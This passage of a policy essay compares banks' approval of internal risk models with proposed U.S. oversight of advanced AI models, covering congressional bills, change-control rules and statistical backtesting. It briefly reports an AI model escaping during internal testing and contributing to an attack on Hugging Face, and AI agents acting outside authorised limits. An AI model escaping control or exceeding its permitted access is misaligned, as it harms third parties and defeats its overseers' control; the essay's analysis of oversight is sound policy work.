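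The defaults also have to be strict enough to make applying worthwhile. In the example, a bank that builds a good model saves €24.3 million of capital, which pays for better data and records. If AI developers could easily work under the defaults, few would spend months proving that their own safeguards were better. If the defaults were so strict that hardly anyone could sell a model under them, the supervisor would again hesitate to refuse. The designer of such a law would probably have to adjust the defaults after seeing how many developers applied.

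Opponents and supporters also disagree about who should write the safety standards. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. They argued that technology companies have repeatedly shown they can't be trusted to write their own rules. But most people who know how to isolate a test network for an advanced model work for those companies, so officials working alone might write standards that experienced engineers could see were useless.

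Officials can use the companies' knowledge without letting them make the final decision. They could collect the security measures that several developers already use, have outside engineers attack them, and publish the ones that withstand the attacks. The Basel Committee also relied on outsiders when it tied risk weights in the standardised approach to agency ratings. Companies usually pay the agencies that rate them, so an AI supervisor that relied on outside testers should choose the testers itself and pay them from a fee on all developers.

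The hardest objection is that the defaults might be less safe than the developer's own plan. A fixed list can't anticipate every model, and attackers who defeat a measure at one company could use the same method at the others. Similarly, the standardised approach can require less capital for risky borrowers than the internal model does, so refusing permission to use the model could leave a bank with less capital.

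A law could partly solve this by treating the defaults as a minimum, so that a developer that had promised stronger safeguards would have to keep them after a refusal. The supervisor would also need a separate power to stop a model that was too dangerous even under the defaults, which are designed for ordinary cases.

The third default is aimed at escapes during internal tests, like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It would have to apply from the day a developer starts testing a model, well before the developer asks permission to release it.

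### Who could stop a model under the proposals in Congress

No U.S. federal law requires a developer to get permission for a model or its framework. In 2026, members of Congress, an advanced AI developer and several advocacy groups proposed ways for the government to stop dangerous models. The table compares five proposals as they stood at the beginning of December.

| Proposal | Who may stop a model | On what finding | Before or after release | Status |
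|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Either, including development and internal use | Introduced in July; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | The federal government; negotiators were still discussing its powers | The model is unsafe | Before | No published text in mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable and imminent danger above a set level of harm | Either, including development and internal use | Private draft |
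| National AI Charter Act | Federal officials | The developer has not shown that a high-risk system is safe | Before, with shutdown powers afterwards | Outline without bill text |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident has occurred | After | Introduced in July |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the most detailed procedure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

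The Secretary can start with a provisional order. Unless the danger is too urgent, the developer must first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and the developer then has ten days to request a hearing. At the hearing, the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the current facts.

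The deadlines are tight. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If the developer waits until day 10 to request a hearing and the Secretary decides on day 40, the Secretary has five days to issue a final order. If the Secretary misses that date, the order lapses, and the Secretary can issue a new provisional order only on materially different facts. These limits protect developers from an official who would keep a model suspended without justifying it, but meeting them would require a well-staffed office.

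A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison.

Anthropic's draft reverses part of this sequence. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relies on reporting by Politico, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other agency could act independently. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, exceed the FRONTIER Act's thresholds of harm, and come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

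Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill's text as an early, private draft. The plan behind it would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

Requiring a judge's ruling would make it harder for a government to suspend a model for political reasons, such as to punish a company for criticising it. But the model could keep running until the judge ruled, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would stop before the developer could argue against the suspension. Anthropic has an interest in limiting the power to suspend its own products. It defends the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", in a statement quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Truthout objects that developers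 could pay the independent evaluators, though under the draft the payment could not depend on the results.

Both texts would be difficult to apply to the evidence that a supervisor is most likely to have. Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a released model helps volunteers write workable plans for a biological weapon. The evaluator would have to alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours if it considered the risk imminent. The developer's lawyers would reply that a study of volunteers shows what the model can do, and that nobody is known to be planning an attack. An official with the power to refuse permission would not have to decide whether the risk was imminent, because the developer would have to show that the model was under the threshold.

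The FRONTIER Act also covers weaknesses that fall short of an emergency, but it gives officials less power over them. Within 180 days of enactment, an Under Secretary of Commerce would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months.

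Safeguards are adequate under the bill if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill sets no figure like the 99.9% that the Basel Committee set for banks, and a developer could argue that a very useful model justifies a considerable risk.

If the outside organisation finds the safeguards inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do in response. The bill sets penalties for failing to reply, but none specifically for rejecting the advice. The Under Secretary's later rules could make some corrections compulsory. Without such rules, officials could know that a framework was poor and have no power to stop the model until the danger was imminent. A bank supervisor with equivalent powers could not act until the bank was close to failing.

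The Senate draft might fill this gap. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

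Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were discussing whether the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. That power would resemble a bank supervisor's right to ask for evidence. The negotiators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week, but they had not published a text four days later.

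Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act comes closest to requiring approval, and she models its licensing system on the oversight of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes an outline under which an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, while smaller companies would apply to a new federal authority. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years. High-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release.

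The plan would require AI companies to hold a charter, as banks do, but it has no counterpart to the standardised approach, which a bank can use if its own risk model is refused. A supervisor can refuse a bank permission to use a risk model without threatening its charter, because the two decisions are separate. Under the plan, an AI company without a charter could not operate at all.

Congress would also face heavy lobbying over each large company, whereas an agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, charters national banks. The separate approval of high-risk systems is more useful to anyone designing a regime like the one for bank models, though it would still need default safeguards for the systems that officials refuse.

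The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, but only after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It therefore probably would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

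Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until Congress created an agency to protect the public from it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Among these proposals, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to providing default safeguards. It lets the Secretary write a restriction that applies only when "specified safeguards or security measures" are absent. For example, an order could forbid a developer to offer a model unless the developer uses identity checks and biological filters. The order must also describe any correction that would remove the danger.

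The Secretary would choose these measures during an emergency, for one model at a time. If the Under Secretary published a standard set in advance, as part of the minimum requirements for frameworks, developers could prepare for it and officials would not have to devise measures in a crisis.

According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought it could become part of a larger bill eligible for a vote in December. The election on 3 November then gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. Trahan is reworking the bill so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She published an outline on 19 November but had not published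 new text a week later.

President Trump, who has called the fear that AI will take over the world a hoax, could veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each house, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

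## Controlling changes and errors after permission

A supervisor approves one version of a bank's risk model, but the bank will later want to revise it as new data arrive, its customers change and its staff find mistakes. Some revisions will lower the bank's capital requirement. The supervisor therefore needs rules on which revisions the bank can make without approval, and a way to find out when an approved model is wrong.

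### How the EU sorts model changes

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* puts changes to credit models into three classes. A bank needs permission for a material change. It must notify its supervisor of a less important change at least two months before making it. It can report any other change afterwards, but must do so at least once a year.

An annex lists kinds of change that need permission or notice regardless of their effect on capital. The bank must also calculate how much a change would lower its risk-weighted assets, comparing the old and new versions of the model on the same loans and date. A change is material if it cuts risk-weighted assets by at least 15% for the loans the model covers, or by at least 1.5% for the whole banking group's lending. A cut of at least 5% for the loans the model covers requires two months' notice.

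Suppose the French bank in the earlier example has permission to use a default probability of 0.5% for its €1 billion loan book, which gives risk-weighted assets of €696 million. It now wants to use a lower estimate. The table assumes that the change isn't on either list in the annex and that the loan book is too small a part of the group for the 1.5% trigger to matter.

| New estimate | Risk-weighted assets | Fall | What the bank must do |
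|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | €663 million | 4.7% | Report the change afterwards |
| 0.40% | €627 million | 9.9% | Notify the supervisor two months before |
| 0.35% | €588 million | 15.6% | Wait for permission |

The bank could try to lower the figure from 0.5% to 0.35% in three steps. Each step would cut risk-weighted assets by less than 7%, so none would need permission. The regulation therefore forbids banks to split a material change into smaller ones, and it requires a bank in doubt to choose the stricter class. The bank still classifies its own changes, but the supervisor can object during the two months' notice that the bank chose the wrong class.

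The numerical triggers apply only to decreases. If the bank doubled its estimate to 1%, its risk-weighted assets would rise by about a third without activating any of them. This makes sense, since a bank has little reason to overstate its risk. But the triggers also don't apply when a bank should raise its estimate and doesn't, because there is no change for the supervisor to examine.

### Reviewing and withdrawing permission

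Periodic reviews are meant to catch that kind of drift. *Article 101 Ongoing review of the permission to use internal approaches*, part of the EU's 2013 banking directive, requires supervisors to review each permission at least every three years. They must pay particular attention to changes in the bank's business and to new products, because a model that worked for one kind of lending may fail for another.

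If a model misses a significant risk, the supervisor must have the bank correct the model or must limit the consequences, for example by requiring extra capital. A bank that no longer meets the minimum requirements must either show that the effect is immaterial, where the rules allow this, or submit a plan and a deadline for complying again. If the plan is unlikely to work, the supervisor must demand a better one. If the bank probably can't comply in time, the supervisor must revoke the permission or limit it to the areas that do comply.

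Limiting the permission will often be more practical than revoking it. As in the earlier example of partial approval, returning €400 million of the loans to the standardised approach would increase required capital to €65.4 million. Revoking the whole permission would increase it to €80 million, perhaps during a recession, when the bank would find it hardest to raise the money. A supervisor that could only revoke the whole permission might well put off doing so.

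### The 2026 reforms

By 2026 European supervisors had more model changes than they could examine. The ECB conducted 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, and more than 90% of them followed requests from banks for a first approval or a material change (ECB, 2026). Banks' requests therefore largely determined which models the ECB investigated.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which replaced CEBS and drafts the EU's detailed banking rules, saw the same problem. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) explains that the number of material changes had strained supervisors' resources and delayed improvements to models. Under the draft, most changes would need permission only if they crossed a numerical trigger. A few would always need it, such as replacing a simple formula with a neural network, which is harder to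 interpret and challenge. The draft needed the Commission's endorsement before it could take effect.

Under the draft, a bank must also notify the supervisor before it weakens its validation process by dropping a test without replacing it or lowering a test's pass mark. If it makes validation stricter, it can report the change afterwards. This simple distinction would suit AI frameworks well.

The ECB's own reform took effect on 1 October 2026. A bank can now start using a materially changed model soon after submitting a complete application, if its internal control staff credibly confirm that the model meets the rules. But until the ECB has investigated on site, the bank's risk weights can't fall below 98% of their current level. In the example, an estimate of 0.35% would reduce required capital from €55.7 million to €47 million, but the floor keeps it at €54.6 million until the investigation.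 In sensitive cases, the ECB can still make the bank wait before using the changed model.

The ECB's floor serves much the same purpose as the Basel Committee's transitional floors. It seems well designed, because a bank can install a better model at once but gets little of the financial benefit before an examination. Its weakness is that the first check depends on the bank's own control staff, and that check failed badly at JPMorgan Chase in 2012.

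### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades by its London office. The positions were so large that the press called the trader behind them the London Whale. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs the case from nearly 90,000 documents.

The trades belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank didn't need for lending. They were in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank limited the office's value-at-risk, here an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 5% of days.

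In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit and caused the whole bank to exceed a separate limit. The bank temporarily raised both limits instead of ordering the traders to sell, and on 30 January it approved a new model for the office. The new model lowered the estimate of the office's value-at-risk for 27 January from $132 million to $66 million.

The new model had been in preparation for months, both to improve accuracy and to reduce the office's risk-weighted assets. In December 2011 a manager in London had sent the head of the office a plan to cut those assets by $13 billion, with more than half of the cut coming from changes to models.

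The bank had most of the controls a supervisor would want, but its staff bypassed or hurried them. The model's designer worked with the traders, had never built a value-at-risk model before, and later told investigators that he felt rushed. The bank's internal reviewers found mathematical and operational problems and asked for plans to fix them, but approved the model without setting dates for the repairs. The office never completed them. The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but this time it did only limited testing.

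The model was also badly built. Its designer had to enter trading data into spreadsheets by hand each day, and a calculation error probably halved the volatility the model measured.

The new model did the most damage because the bank did not lower the office's value-at-risk limit to match it. Someone had recommended cutting the limit from $95 million to $70 million. With the limit unchanged, the office went from far over it to $29 million under it. Its traders expanded the portfolio from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March. On 6 April the new model gave a value-at-risk of $68 million, while the old one would have given $192 million. Another risk measure had indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but one of the office's risk managers dismissed the result as "garbage". The bank withdrew the new model on 10 May.

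### What the supervisor knew about the change

In January, JPMorgan notified its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), in routine documents that the new model would sharply reduce measured risk. It also sent copies of internal emails about the model and regular reports of broken limits. The bank's Chief Investment Office exceeded its limits and loss warnings more than 330 times between January and April. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no evidence that the OCC analysed these reports or asked about the trades behind them.

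The OCC asked questions after newspapers reported the trades on 6 April. The bank gave it reassurances and limited data, and by the end of the month the OCC considered the matter closed. In May, a few days before the bank told the public, the OCC learned how serious the problem was. Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* (2013) reports that OCC officials told a Senate hearing they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier.

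The bank shares the blame. It told the OCC in January that it planned to shrink the portfolio, but then tripled it. In February and March it left important figures about the office out of its standard reports, although the OCC should have noticed. In January 2013 the OCC ordered the bank to correct its practices.

American rules required a bank to get the OCC's approval for a value-at-risk model it used to set capital, but not for one it used only to manage its own risk. The Subcommittee concluded that JPMorgan should have obtained approval for this model. The exemption is still a poor idea for models that determine internal limits, because those limits stop traders from taking more risk.

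The traders had a reasonable argument for changing the model. According to its designer, the bank's losses hadn't exceeded the old model's figure on any day in the previous year. With a correct model of that kind, losses should exceed the figure on about 12 days a year. If the days were independent, the chance of having no such days would be less than one in 300,000. The old model probably overstated the risk, at least in calm markets.

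A supervisor therefore couldn't simply forbid changes that lower measured risk. It could have asked why the new figure was half the old one. That would have been hard to answer, because the designer had written that his method would generally give higher figures, and he admitted to investigators that he had never fully understood the old model. A fall of 50% is more than three times the EU's 15% trigger for credit models. The Subcommittee recommended investigating any model that substantially lowers risk results, which would have covered this one.

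### Counting a model's exceptions

When the Basel Committee allowed banks to use their own market-risk models in 1996, it also gave supervisors a way to test the models afterwards. The bank estimates a daily loss that its trading should exceed on only one day in 100. Each day it compares the estimate with the actual result and counts any larger loss as an exception. A correct model should average 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

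Under the Committee's rules, a bank normally multiplied its average risk figure by at least three to get its capital requirement. Five exceptions raised the multiplier to 3.4, and ten or more raised it to four. For a bank with an average figure of €10 million, the requirement would rise from €30 million to €34 million with five exceptions, or to €40 million with ten or more.

If the days are independent, the chance that a correct model has five or more exceptions is

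$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{250}{k}\, 0.01^k \cdot 0.99^{250-k} \approx 0.108$$

The same formula, with 0.02 and 0.98 in place of 0.01 and 0.99, gives the results for a model whose losses exceed its estimate twice as often as they should.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance for a correct model | Chance for a model with twice the proper rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89% | 44% |
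| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.02% | 3% |

A supervisor can be almost certain that a model in the red zone is wrong. A green-zone result is much weaker evidence that a model is right, because a model with twice the proper exception rate has a 44% chance of getting one. Starting the yellow zone at three exceptions would flag 88% of such models, but also 46% of correct ones. The Committee's gradual increases in capital requirements are a reasonable response. The bank has to hold somewhat more capital when the evidence against its model is ambiguous, and the supervisor can ask for an explanation before deciding whether to revoke permission to use the model.

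More data would help. Over 1,000 days, a correct model should have 10 exceptions and the bad model 20. If the supervisor flagged any model with 15 or more, it would wrongly flag the correct model about 8% of the time and miss the bad one about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days take four years, and by then the bank will probably have changed the model.

A count of exceptions also doesn't reflect their size. On 10 April 2012 the London Whale portfolio recorded a loss of $415 million, about six times the value-at-risk that the new model had given for the whole office four days earlier. A backtest would count this as one exception, the same as a loss of $69 million.

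The test also depends on traders recording their losses honestly. The London traders had hidden some of their losses for months by choosing favourable prices for their positions, and JPMorgan later added $660 million to its reported losses for the first quarter. Understated losses produce fewer exceptions, so a supervisor should check the prices before trusting the count.

### When an AI developer changes its framework

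AI developers face much looser rules on changes than banks do. SB 53 requires developers to publish a changed framework and a justification within 30 days only if the change is material. The text archived by AGORA doesn't define a material change or distinguish changes that strengthen a framework from those that weaken it. It also doesn't specify which version binds the developer before publication. A developer could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later, and a court would have to decide whether the old framework still applied.

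Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for dangerous capabilities, shows how much a developer can change its own commitments. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relied more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

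Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful developer pauses alone while less careful competitors continue, the pause may not make anyone safer, and the developer loses its influence over how the technology develops. Critics reply that the new exception applies when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners, and that every other developer can make the same excuse. The news site Transformer titled its article on the rewrite *The end of voluntary pauses*.

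Anthropic has a point about the limits of what one company can achieve by pausing, but its argument supports a common rule better than it supports letting each company release itself from its promises. A bank that complains, even correctly, that its rivals hold less capital must still persuade its supervisor before holding less itself. An AI supervisor could bind all the developers in its jurisdiction at once, which would remove much of the competitive pressure, though not the pressure from developers abroad.

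The EU's three classes could be adapted to frameworks like this:

| Change to the framework | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Raises a capability threshold, removes a safeguard or a promise to pause, or lets more executives overrule a test result | Wait for permission |
| Replaces one test with another that is meant to be equally strict | Notify the supervisor 30 days before and file results from both tests |
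| Adds a safeguard, lowers a threshold or adds a test | Report the change afterwards |

The supervisor would need results from both the old and new tests because a developer can weaken its framework without changing a threshold. If a developer replaced the volunteer study in the earlier draft standard with one that set harder tasks, it might find smaller effects for every model. If it had to run both tests on the same model, the supervisor would see the difference, as the OCC could have by comparing $132 million with $66 million.

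The comparison would be less exact than a bank's. A bank can run two models on identical loans, so any difference in the results comes from the models. Results from tests with volunteers also vary by chance. With 200 people in each group and the success rates in the earlier example, two runs of the same test could easily differ by 3 percentage points. The difference that triggers new tests would therefore have to be fairly large, or the developer would have to recruit many more people.

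Strict control of changes could also discourage developers from making promises, because they would need permission to drop them. This matters less for banks, which must meet minimum requirements whatever they promise. If California added permission for changes to SB 53 without such requirements, the rule would constrain the most cautious developers more than those that had promised little.

### Why a record without catastrophes proves little

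An AI supervisor would also like to backtest a developer's claim that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The obvious evidence is that none has happened so far. If each trial carries the same chance *p* of a catastrophe and the trials are independent, the chance of no catastrophe in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that such a record leaves plausible, a statistician looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

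$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 releases without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the chance of one is about 3% per release. The models could be safe, but they could also cause a catastrophe about once every 33 releases. To show that the chance is below one in 1,000 per release, developers would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. Five developers each releasing a major model every 110 days, the 2024 pace mentioned earlier, would take about 180 years to reach that number.

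Each release leads to millions of conversations, so a developer might count each conversation, rather than each release, as a trial. This lowers the limit on the rate per trial but raises the number of trials by the same factor, so the record still can't rule out the same average number of catastrophes. For example, if a developer's models handle a billion conversations in a year without a catastrophe, the limit falls to three per billion conversations. If they handle another billion the next year, the record can't rule out an average of three catastrophes in that year.

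In practice, the situation is worse because the trials are neither identical nor independent. Developers release more capable models each year, and a record from models that couldn't design a pathogen provides almost no information about a model that can. One published method for bypassing the filters could affect millions of conversations at once.

Bank supervisors partly get around the same problem by checking default probabilities, because defaults happen every year.

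### Near misses and incident reports

An AI supervisor could similarly test claims about events that happen often enough to count. Suppose a developer says that its filters block 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and an outside team makes 250 attempts. If the claim is correct, about 2.5 should succeed, by the same arithmetic as for the bank's trading losses. A filter that let through 2% of attempts would have a 44% chance of allowing four or fewer.

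Unlike a bank supervisor, the AI supervisor doesn't have to wait for trading days to pass. It can ask the team for 2,500 attempts to get past the filter. A filter with the claimed 1% failure rate should let through about 25, and one with twice that rate about 50. If the supervisor rejected any filter that let through 37 or more, it would misjudge either one less than 3% of the time. The attempts would have to be varied, though, because repeating one successful trick 100 times would reveal no more about the filter than using it once.

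Supervisors could treat near misses in the same way. In 2026 several developers disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their authorised limits during testing. A developer could predict how often this will happen, for example once in 10,000 tasks, or about 100 times in a million. If the records showed 150 cases in a million tasks, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer would have to explain why its prediction was wrong. Until it did, it might be allowed to run such tests only under extra supervision.

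The supervisor can't calculate the rate of catastrophes from near misses alone. It would also need to know what share of near misses turn into catastrophes, and the 3/*n* limit applies to that share too. If 100 near misses have all ended harmlessly, the share could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Near misses are more useful for finding out whether a developer is getting better or worse at containing its models, and which safeguard failed each time.

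SB 53's incident reports could supply some of this information. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too. But the law's definition can leave out a serious escape that injures nobody, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. To collect near misses, a law would have to cover events that matter mainly because of what they could have led to.

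The reports would also need to say how many tasks the models performed, because ten incidents in a million tasks are much more worrying than ten in a billion. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report this. And because the state's yearly summary will be anonymous, outsiders won't be able to tell whether one company accounts for most of the incidents.

Developers would also need a common definition of an incident, for the same reason that the Basel Committee fixed a definition of default. If one company logs every blocked attempt to leave a test environment and another logs only successful escapes, their counts can't be compared. An AI supervisor could set a rule as mechanical as the 90-day threshold for late loans. For example, any use of a computer or password that the developer hadn't authorised could count as an incident, regardless of what staff believed the model was trying to do.

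Even with a common definition, a low count may only mean that the developer didn't look very hard. A developer that reviews all its agents' activity will find more incidents than one that reviews a 1% sample. Punishing high counts would give developers an incentive to look less, just as the London traders had an incentive to record smaller losses. The supervisor should therefore penalise developers for incidents they failed to detect or report, and use the reported ones mainly to decide where to examine next. To check the records, it could plant a few staged incidents in a developer's systems and see how many appear in the next report.

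## How accurate approved bank models proved to be

A bank's credit model can rank borrowers wrongly, or it can rank them correctly but underestimate all their default probabilities. Banks with approved models largely agreed on how to rank large borrowers but often disagreed on how likely those borrowers were to default. Several studies found that banks with the most to gain from low estimates tended to report the lowest ones.

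### The same borrowers at 32 banks

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) asked 32 large international banks to rate the same governments, banks and large companies as of June 2012. Because the borrowers were the same, differences between the estimates had to come mainly from the banks' methods or their national rules.

The banks ranked the borrowers in much the same order but disagreed about how likely each borrower was to default and how much a lender would lose if it did. The banks agreed most closely on companies and least on governments, which rarely default and so provide little data.

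The Committee then assumed that each of the 32 banks reported capital of 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and recalculated that ratio using the median bank's risk weights. The ratio would stay between 9% and 11% for 22 of the banks, but for a few outliers it would move by as much as 2 points, to about 8% or 12%. The Basel II minimum is 8%, so some banks that appeared to have a comfortable margin would have had almost none by their peers' standards.

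The calculation assumes that a bank's deviation on the test borrowers holds for all its lending to governments, banks and companies, which made up about 40% of the participants' risk-weighted assets for credit. More fundamentally, the exercise measured consistency rather than accuracy, because nobody knew the borrowers' true risk. The median is only a point of comparison, and 32 banks could agree on a figure that was too low.

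Critics of internal models often cite much larger differences. Among 67 banks in the same report, the average risk weight for credit ranged from 11% to 62%. The Basel Committee attributed up to three quarters of this variation to the assets the banks held. A bank with mostly home loans should have a lower average risk weight than one that lends to small companies.

### Risk weights before and after approval

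In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013) followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. All the banks got permission between 2007 and 2010 to use their own credit estimates. The economists compared each bank's risk-weighted assets, as a share of total assets, before and after permission, controlling for bank size, loan volume, economic growth and calendar year.

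The share fell by 2.9 percentage points after approval, from an average of 51.5%. For the average bank, this raised the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

A fall alone proves little, because Basel II was meant to lower the capital requirement for safe loans. Mariathasan and Merrouche considered four explanations: banks had moved into safer assets, the old rules had overstated the risk, the new models contained honest mistakes, or banks had chosen assumptions that made their risk look low. They could not observe banks' motives, so they looked for patterns that fit one explanation better than the others.

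The test for safer assets was inconclusive. Few banks published their loans by category, which left only 148 yearly observations, and in one version of the test the effect of approval was no longer statistically significant.

If the old rules had simply been too strict, banks could have held less capital without becoming more fragile. The economists looked at banks that failed, merged under pressure or needed public money during the crisis. Reported risk rose beforehand at banks that weren't yet using their own estimates. It didn't rise at approved banks, and it fell at those with little capital.

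Mariathasan and Merrouche compared countries to separate honest mistakes from deliberate choices. Risk weights fell less where external audit rules were strong, for instance where auditors had to report a bank's misconduct to its supervisor, and more where the supervisor had many approved banks to oversee. In their published article (2014), they also report larger falls at banks with little capital and in countries with a weak legal framework for supervision.

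They assume that closer supervision would do little to improve an honestly mistaken model, and so conclude that part of the fall was strategic. That assumption is doubtful, since an independent examiner can find an error in a calculation without knowing more than the bank about its borrowers. Either way, the link with supervision matters to someone designing an approval regime, though countries with strong audit rules may differ from others in ways the study didn't capture. The approvals also coincided with the financial crisis, when banks were changing their holdings for many other reasons.

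### German companies with more than one lender

The most detailed evidence comes from Germany, where supervisors approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time. A bank with one portfolio approved and another still pending estimated default probabilities for both, but only the estimates for the approved portfolio affected its capital requirement.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the German central bank's loan records up to 2012 to compare approved portfolios with those awaiting approval. Suppose a machine-tool maker borrows from two banks, one with the loan in an approved portfolio and the other with it in a portfolio awaiting approval. The two banks' estimates of the chance that the company will default in the next year should be about the same.

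On average, the estimates in approved portfolios were 22% to 29% lower for the same company in the same year. In the earlier example of a €1 billion loan book, lowering an estimate of 0.5% by a quarter would cut required capital from €55.7 million to €48.6 million.

Estimates for the approved portfolios were also lower than actual default rates. Behn and colleagues put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points in an earlier version of the study. Estimates for the portfolios awaiting approval did not have this bias. In the 2021 version, they roughly calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the approved loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

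A recession does not seem to explain the gap. Defaults naturally exceed estimates in a recession, because a default probability is meant to be a long-run average, but the gap appeared in every year of the study, including the German recovery. A recession should also have affected the portfolios awaiting approval. The banks charged higher interest on the approved loans, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than their estimates implied. An examiner applying the use test could have looked for this difference between the interest rates and the estimates.

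Estimates of default risk for existing loans did not change significantly when a portfolio gained approval, so banks apparently didn't use approval to lower the estimated risk of borrowers they already had. Underestimation was worse among new loans. For approved loans made in the year after the reform, the estimates for 2009 fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than for loans made in the year before. For 2010 the difference was about 1 percentage point.

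Behn and colleagues compare this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for its result. Suppose a model gives two companies the same default probability, but the loan officer knows that one is about to lose its main customer. Both loans require the same capital, but the weaker company will pay more interest. If the bank chooses the weaker company often enough, its model will underestimate defaults even though the model hasn't changed.

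Before approving a bank's risk model, a supervisor would test it on loans the bank made when the model's estimates did not affect its capital requirements. The model could deserve to pass and still become inaccurate afterwards, because approval gave the bank a reason to lend differently.

The study doesn't rule out every other explanation. Comparing loans to the same company removes differences between borrowers but not between models, and banks may have sought approval first for the portfolios where their models gave the lowest risk estimates. But supervisors withheld approval until they were comfortable with a model, so the approved models should have been more reliable. Within the approved portfolios, banks that were short of capital also underestimated risk more.

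### Banks that share a loan

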